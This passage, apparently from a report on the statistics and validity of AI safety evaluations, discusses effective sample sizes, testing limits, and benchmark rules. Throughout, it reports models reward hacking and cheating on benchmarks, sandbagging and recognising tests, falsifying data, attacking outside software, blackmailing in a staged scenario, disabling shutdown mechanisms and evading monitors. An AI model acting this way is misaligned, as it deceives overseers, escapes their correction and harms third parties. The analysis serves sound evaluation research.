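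On GAIA level 3, GPT-5's results varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, even though its correlation was higher. The variance between runs of the same question, calculated from Mustahsan and colleagues' figures, is about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. They interpret the higher correlation as greater consistency, but their figures suggest it is higher because GPT-5 solves some questions nearly always and others rarely, while GPT-4o fails almost all of them. A safety case should therefore report the variance between runs alongside the correlation.

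The estimate also needs many runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, it was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimate stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

All these calculations assume that repeated runs of a task are independent. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success and makes ten independent attempts, the number of successes has a standard deviation of 1.6. Results that vary more than this are overdispersed, which might happen if a slow server affects all the runs made on one afternoon. If the correlation between each pair of the ten runs is 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 3.0.

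*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, finds signs of overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. A beta-binomial model, in which the chance of success varies at random around the value predicted from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, fits the data much better than a model with only ability and difficulty. Agent rankings hardly change, but the standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws, finds the same pattern in repeated passes over its tasks. Some of the extra variation may come from tasks that happen to suit one agent, which a simple model of ability and difficulty would miss, rather than from dependence between runs.

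### How many independent observations a test contains

Correlation has a larger effect when many observations come from one simulated world. If there are *N* observations in total, *m* in each world, and any two in the same world have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose an evaluator runs five worlds of 20 agents each, with ρ = 0.3, and none of the 100 agents misbehaves. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 clean observations count as about 15 independent ones. Using 15 instead of 100 in the formula for a clean record raises the upper bound from 3 percent to 18 percent. The table shows the results for other ways of dividing the 100 agents.

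| Worlds | Agents per world | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 6% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 60% |

Adding agents to each of the five worlds would hardly help. Even with a million per world, the effective sample size would stay below 5/0.3, or about 17.

The bounds are rough because the formula corrects the variance of an average and doesn't give the exact chance of a clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model instead. For the five worlds, that model gives a bound of about 10 percent, which is below 18 percent but more than three times the figure for independent agents. If all the agents in a world always behaved alike, there would be only five observations and the bound would be 45 percent.

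An evaluator can't estimate ρ from results with no failures, because 100 identical outcomes contain no information about how failures cluster. The estimate has to come from similar tests in which some agents failed. For the Vending-Bench Arena emails, the effective sample size given earlier implies a correlation of only about 0.06, but each run contained so many emails that this was enough to reduce the effective sample size to about a tenth of the number of emails.

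Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when several questions are about the same text. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for such groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

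A reader can make these corrections only if the report gives the number of observations and explains what counts as one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result comes from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's is a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts allowed ranges from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge. A reader cannot put any of these counts straight into the formula for independent runs, or calculate a bound from a "0%" reported without a count.

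### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before there were AI agents. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could support such a figure. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other evidence about it. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

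*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the test must run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. These figures depend on a particular way of representing ignorance, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic, but they argue that no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

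Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait for the first failure would be over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't save enough time, because the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often. In one program they analysed, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken about 340,000 years.

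A very low failure rate can be calculated from the failure rates of several less reliable parts, but only if the parts fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of simultaneous failures directly would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. A safety case that multiplies an agent's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures also assumes independence.

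Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so separate systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They add that once long tests are easy to run, the main doubt is about the harness and whatever decides if a result is correct. For AI agents, a judge model often makes that decision. If the judge catches only 4 failures in 10, as one did in the MM-ToolSandBox study described earlier, 30,000 apparently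 clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 4,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Prior evidence

One reply to the classic argument is that evaluators rarely start from ignorance. They may know how a developer trained a model and how earlier models behaved. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but a short test adds little to it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and that passes a 1,000-hour test. An observer can conclude that it meets the requirement only if, before the test, they already gave it roughly a 46 percent chance of running that long.

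That belief needs evidence of its own, and a developer's track record is usually short. If all *n* earlier models met the requirement, and the observer started with no other information, the chance that the next one does too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models in a row, that is 6/7, or about 86 percent. This assumes the new model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when developers release models because they are more capable. It also assumes the developer knows the earlier models were safe, though the only evidence may be that nobody has noticed a failure yet.

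### Deliberately hard tests

Another reply is to make the model more likely to fail during the test. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team does not succeed against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their earlier value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often.

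A failed attack is evidence that a model is acceptable only to the extent that attacks succeed more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. If attackers succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a failed attack reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Evaluators therefore have to measure both rates. To measure the rate for unsafe models, they need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and they must assume that the tested model would be equally easy to expose. According to the paper, a whole attack campaign counts as one observation, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. A second observation requires a different team to start again.

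Hard tests are common in other kinds of engineering because a bridge that holds twice its normal load, for example, should also hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this reasoning carries over to software, which may fail on a specific combination of ordinary events rather than under greater stress. An AI agent that resists a skilled attacker could still make a dangerous mistake on a routine request that no attacker thought to try.

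### Forecasting rare behaviour

A clean record also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a perfectly safe response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure by estimating the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They do this either by sampling many responses or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They then fit a line to the risks of the ten riskiest prompts in the test set, on a transformed scale, and extend it to estimate the risk of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

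Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If *p* is the chance of a harmful response from the riskiest prompt, −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts will reduce −ln *p* by another quarter. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a *p* of about 0.6 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2 percent. If the model had responded only once to each of the first 1,000 prompts, probably none of the responses would have been harmful.

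Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest misuse prompt, 72 percent of forecasts across all the test sizes were that close, and 34 percent were underestimates. Forecasts this accurate can be used to warn a developer of a problem that a small test would miss, but they are less useful for showing that a risk is just below a threshold, since an error of a factor of ten could easily mean that the true risk is above it.

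The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses. The pattern among the ten riskiest prompts must also continue far beyond the test set. If a rare type of prompt causes failures by a different route and the test set contains none of that type, the forecasts will not predict those failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a widely used model may receive billions of prompts.

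Evaluators can also estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If three types have each appeared once in 300 runs, the estimate is 1 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however long the evaluator continues testing. The researchers checked the bound on repeated samples from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, for which they could calculate the true value. The approach assumes that sessions in use resemble those in the test and that people can sort failures into stable types.

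Both methods are harder to apply to long agent runs than to single replies. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Repeating that with agent runs at $10 each would cost at least $10 million, and the forecast would still apply only to starting points like those in the test.

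## When a repeatable result measures the wrong thing

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if the answer is about what the evaluator wanted to know. More runs improve only reliability. Suppose a loophole raises an agent's score by 10 points in every repeat of a benchmark, and chance adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical error of an average over *n* repeats is then

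√(10² + 1.5²/*n*).

That comes to 10.1 points for one repeat and 10.0 for a hundred. The hundred repeats would only put a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong score. Faulty tasks can cause this kind of error, and so can the model if it exploits the scoring, looks up the answer, refuses the question, or acts differently because it recognises a test.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Its effect is easy to see in the "time horizons" that METR, a nonprofit, estimates for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating success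 to task length. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them.

The correction was much harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

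| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If a developer had to add safeguards at 40 hours, the usual rule would put the model below the threshold and the other two would put it above. Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the runs as successes gives credit for exploiting flaws in the test environment that a real target may not have.

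METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A safety case that cited this conclusion would therefore rely mostly on evidence from outside METR's test.

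The problem affects multiple models and sets of tasks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### Leaked answers and refusals

A benchmark is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data or if an agent can find them during the test. The second kind of contamination is hard to prevent in BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web, because agents need web access to attempt it.

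Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes such a correction. A month after publication, an improved detection program flagged 11 problems, missed by the original program, that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

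The correction barely changes the score, but the 8 correct reruns show that a model that used a leaked answer may also be able to solve the problem without it. If the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual rule understates its time horizon, which makes an inability argument look stronger than it is. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task removes the need to guess whether the model could have solved it without the loophole. But this works only for loopholes that someone has found, and Anthropic's first program had missed all 11.

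Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge related to biological threats. Astra scored 63.3 percent, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete answers as correct, the score was 90 percent. The difference is 16 questions, and Astra needed only 10 more correct answers to reach the baseline. Rerunning the test would probably have produced refusals again. A safety case that assumes attackers can get past refusals should use the higher figure, or results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology and kept the corresponding safeguards.

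### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or it may deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It gave the model an incentive to score below 50 percent, in the form of information suggesting that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly.

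The model's written reasoning makes this result less reassuring. In 52 percent of samples, the model showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test, and in some it identified a test of sandbagging or deception. The figure was 0 percent in the comparison condition, which gave the model no incentive to do badly. The information that created the incentive apparently also revealed the test, and the model may have answered correctly because it recognised that it was being tested.

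The result still shows that the model almost never sandbagged in samples where it didn't mention a test. Even if every wrong answer came from these samples, which made up 48 percent of the total, accuracy in them would have been about 99.2 percent. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and the figures can't rule that out.

Results for newer models are just as hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the newer model may recognise tests less often, or may recognise them without saying so. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort.

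GPT-5.5's rate of evaluation awareness is different in each of these comparisons, and the overall rate in its own system card is 22.1 percent. The tests, model versions or reasoning settings presumably differed. A rate therefore means little unless it is compared with another model's rate on the same tests.

Apollo's work on Astra shows that a precise result can prove little. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many runs, the sampling uncertainty in Astra's rate is small, with a range of about 0.10 to 0.27 percent. Apollo still judged that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days.

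Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's open-source software. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that none of this might be real. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. AISI doesn't yet know whether that is the case. It also notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

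### Contrived scenarios and real dispositions

Some misbehaviour is too rare or too harmful to wait for, so researchers write scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025), the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, faced replacement, and learned from an email that an employee was having an affair. In several runs, the model blackmailed the employee, and explicit warnings in the prompt didn't stop the behaviour.

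In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) criticise this study and much of the other research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They point out that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the original researchers acknowledge in their supplementary material. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little idea of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

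"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted all the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the answers.

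Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in the well-known story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, and nobody has published the prompts or the transcript.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions. In one sandbagging study, models answered certain questions wrongly after researchers told them to, which could simply mean that the models follow instructions. For tests with conflicting goals, Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, wavering over a shutdown command may reflect the conflict in its instructions rather than a wish to survive.

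Two Anthropic researchers have defended the blackmail study. Aengus Lynch told Transformer, for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that the team did close off alternatives until the harmful action looked like the best way to reach the goal, but that the model could always decide the action was harmful and accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger said the team had always presented the study as a stress test, not as an example of normal use. These are good defences of the study as proof that the behaviour is possible, but they don't address the complaint about how often it happens, which the study was not designed to measure.

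### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The same disagreement arose over experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Each model worked on a series of simple problems and learned partway through that its machine would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so they could finish.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in this environment and attributes the behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

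Palisade had tried a similar change with other models in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, where, in its strongest prompt, it told them that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often didn't end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper, reports that across thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, resistance depended on the model, how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that usually carries the developer's rules.

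With that many trials, chance is not a reasonable explanation for the behaviour, but commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disagreed about what it shows. One argued that researchers should measure how strongly a model is drawn to avoiding shutdown, not whether some prompt can prevent it. On this view, Gemini's reasoning included the idea that staying on would help with the task, but an explicit instruction outweighed it. A contrived scenario could therefore reveal a real disposition that ordinary prompts happen to suppress. Another commenter replied that the experiment adds little evidence of a general drive for self-preservation.

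Palisade's later paper also describes the models as resisting shutdown in order to complete a task, so the two teams' views are closer than the debate suggests. For a safety case, a drive to finish the task is still a hazard. We would expect trouble wherever a safeguard keeps an agent from its goal, including in situations that don't involve shutdown.

How much a measured behavior matters in practice depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur. When AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, malicious actions fell from 60 in 499 runs (12.0 percent) to 2 in 500 (0.4 percent). If a tenth of similar tasks in real use left the limits unstated, the overall rate would be about 1.6 percent (0.1 × 12.0 + 0.9 × 0.4). If half of them did, it would be 6.2 percent.

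A developer also can't assume that users will write clear instructions. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes a report on one of AISI's earlier cyber evaluations, which said that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour observed, but that the need for them wasn't obvious beforehand. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that better prompts can solve the problem in general, because so much depends on context that models fail to account for.

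### Ways to check validity

Reading the trajectories is the most direct check. It exposed the reward hacking behind GPT-5.4's first estimate, and it can show whether a model failed a task or refused it. But a METR evaluation produces about 1,000 long runs, so people mostly read the ones that software or a colleague has flagged.

The model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers to match a hint but often didn't mention the hint. OpenAI's monitors couldn't reliably detect sandbagging when the company instructed Astra to hide it, so finding no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that there was none. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

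Varying the scenario shows which features produce the behaviour. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never use such language. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected other models from shutdown even without such language in the prompt. Removing one trigger therefore doesn't rule out others, and evaluators can only vary the features that somebody has thought of.

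Researchers also need to check the measuring instrument. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes near-zero rates of scheming that a colleague reproduced with three other models across six scenarios. The researchers then found that their detector had missed a response plainly visible in the transcripts. Agreement between teams is weak support for a result if they use the same flawed detector or scenario.

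Another remedy is to start from real use. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions, removed the last turn from each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one while a language model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. When shown a real trajectory and a simulated one from Astra, a judge model mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

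This method shows ordinary behaviour better than an invented scenario does, but it leaves out part of what makes agents hard to test. Earlier models produced the first part of each conversation, so Astra didn't have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. OpenAI's employees may also use the model differently from its customers. The absolute rates are less dependable than the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour was 0.135 percent in this simulation and about 0.25 percent in the one OpenAI ran before its release.

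Models can still suspect they are being tested when an evaluation uses real tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 percent of the simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes evaluation awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement. However, the check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the test without showing it in its reasoning, and the remaining tasks may differ from the ones OpenAI left out.

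Once a model is in use, developers and researchers can look for actual incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) recommends this because laboratory scenarios are often unrealistic and may show only that a model can scheme when prompted to. But people have to notice and report real incidents, and an outside researcher rarely knows how many uses went smoothly. Incidents also come too late to inform the first decision to deploy, though they can show that an existing safety case needs revision.

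## How agent benchmarks make their results repeatable

Benchmark makers can prevent some errors by setting rules for how people run a test and report the score. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Results from different teams are hard to compare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine agent benchmarks and found that only two had earlier results for four or more of their models in the same harness.

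### Six evaluations compared

The tables below cover SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench, METR's time-horizon suite, Online-Mind2Web and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites, such as applying a filter in an online shop. HAL is a Princeton-led project that uses shared software to run nine existing benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web and parts of SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench.

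| Evaluation | Runs per task | Uncertainty reported | Environment and resources | Harness and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Usually one | Usually none | Fixed code and tests for each task | Chosen by each tester |
| τ-bench | Up to eight | Pass^k | Fixed records, but a model plays the customer | Chosen by each tester |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | At least five | 95% interval | Versioned containers with standard limits | Submitter names the agent and model; time limits are fixed |
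| Online-Mind2Web, as run by HAL | Usually one | Usually none | Live websites | Two named harnesses; costs published |
| METR's time horizons | Six | 95% interval | Versioned set of tasks | Chosen for each model on separate practice tasks |
| HAL | Usually one | Usually none | Separate container or machine for each task | Named harnesses; tokens and costs published |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that SWE-bench scores usually come from a single run of each task. τ-bench has reported consistency across repeated attempts from the start. In an early example from the newsletter of TinyFish, an AI company, GPT-4o succeeded on over 60 percent of τ-bench tasks in one attempt, but on fewer than 25 percent in all eight attempts.

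Terminal-Bench has the most detailed rules for outside entries. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* asks for at least five runs of every task, on the right version of each task, with no changes to the time or resource limits. Snorkel AI says the leaderboard for version 2.0 gives each entry a 95 percent interval. Repeated runs can narrow that interval only partly, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 89 tasks. If an agent solves half the tasks, and the variance comes equally from differences between tasks and differences between runs, the standard error is about 5.3 percentage points with one run per task, 4.1 with five, and 3.7 with unlimited runs.

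METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small practice set of tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger test set. This lets it adapt the harness to each model without tuning it to the test tasks.

The remaining three points concern whether anyone else can check the result.

| Evaluation | Trajectories | Validity checks | Reruns by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | HAL publishes its runs on 50 tasks | People screened the tasks in advance | Several, including ten repeats of all 500 tasks |
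| τ-bench | HAL publishes its airline runs | Outside teams found faulty tasks and leaked examples | Several, mostly on the airline tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Required for successful runs | A judge model looks for reward hacking, then people review the entry | Anthropic's scores differed from the leaderboard |
| Online-Mind2Web, as run by HAL | Published in encrypted form | HAL's log inspection did not cover it | HAL itself is an outside rerun |
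| METR's time horizons | Score data and analysis code are public | Software and staff flag runs, and several people review them | Possible only for the public tasks, about 15% |
| HAL | Published in encrypted form | Log inspection on four of the nine benchmarks | Others have reanalysed its data |

Terminal-Bench introduced several of its checks after people broke the rules. In 2025, an agent called OB-1 reached the leaderboard with altered time limits. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), OB-1's makers resubmitted it with the correct limits and it again scored highest. Terminal-Bench later reported that OB-1 had also stored encrypted solutions inside its program, and that the maintainers had removed it. Another agent, Pilot, had copied each task's tests into its own setup. A third, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its instructions, so the maintainers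 changed those scores to zero.

These checks are mainly designed to catch scores that are too high. Terminal-Bench requires trajectories for the runs that passed because an agent may have cheated in them. An inability argument depends on the runs that failed, so a developer who borrows a leaderboard's rules for a safety case should provide trajectories for the failed runs too.

### What HAL standardises and what it found

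Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. A model tested at several reasoning settings counts as one model. The study cost about $40,000, and the researchers could not afford to test every combination of model, harness and benchmark.

HAL's shared software gives all the benchmarks one interface. An agent only has to provide one function that takes tasks and returns answers. The software starts the agent in a separate container or virtual machine, records every call to the model, adds up tokens and costs, and passes the answers to the benchmark's own scoring program. It can use hundreds of machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

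The agents still run in different harnesses inside this software. Most are specialised, such as one written for reproducing research papers, but the team also built a general-purpose harness and tried it on three benchmarks. Specialised harnesses did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests that skill, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Standard software therefore removes many accidental differences between tests, but evaluators still have to judge which harness gives a fair picture of the model.

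Kapoor and colleagues say they ran most HAL evaluations only once, without statistical validation, because of the cost. Five repeats of the whole study would have cost about $200,000. The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 on Online-Mind2Web. The researchers skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected that test to cost about $20,000.

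The lack of repeats weakens one of the study's best-known findings. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a model given more reasoning effort scored the same or lower. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in accuracy in most cases. But if extra reasoning made no difference, chance would produce an equal or lower score in at least 18 of the 36 comparisons. The result is evidence against a large, consistent benefit from extra reasoning, but it is not good evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

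The log inspection is more informative. The researchers used Docent, a program in which language models search trajectories for specified behaviours, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Their main analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks:

- In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research test, agents found the official answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
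- In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- In more than 60 percent of failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction.

The second finding matters most for inability arguments, because some of these agents might have succeeded in a working environment. The researchers can't say how many without restoring each run to the point where the obstacle appeared, removing it and letting the agent continue.

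They also examined τ-bench, where a harness in the official code contained examples from the benchmark itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and left that harness out of the results.

Other errors came from companies that serve the models. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the new version came out, so results from the day before were not comparable with later ones. OpenRouter could send one request to a copy of a model that stored each number in 4 bits and the next to a copy that used 8. When a provider limited the number of requests, some harnesses failed without reporting an error, and the benchmark counted the missing answers as wrong.

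Scoring programs can make mistakes too. On Princeton University's *HAL* website, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.8 percent on CORE-Bench Hard when graded automatically and 95.5 percent when graded manually, a difference of eight of the 45 tasks. The team now considers the benchmark solved. It has paused adding new models to HAL to work on measuring reliability, so the leaderboard is more useful for learning about the method than for identifying the best current agents.

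*Agent Evaluation Reliability* used a later set of HAL's data, with 29,923 runs, to examine which rankings would hold if the test changed. Its reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. The coefficient was at least 0.935 on every benchmark when each model and harness were ranked as a pair, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 when models were ranked separately from their harnesses. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models alone by at most about 0.10, because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses. HAL's shortage of repeated runs also limits this analysis. When one combination of model and harness fails a task that others solve, the data can't show whether it is bad at that task or failed once by chance.

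### How far an environment can be fixed

A benchmark can remove nearly all chance from the environment if it simulates everything the agent interacts with. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for 33 tasks in which an agent has to use temporary links, passwords and codes from online services. In one task, the agent gets three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If the agent leaves the 10-second link until last, that link will have expired.

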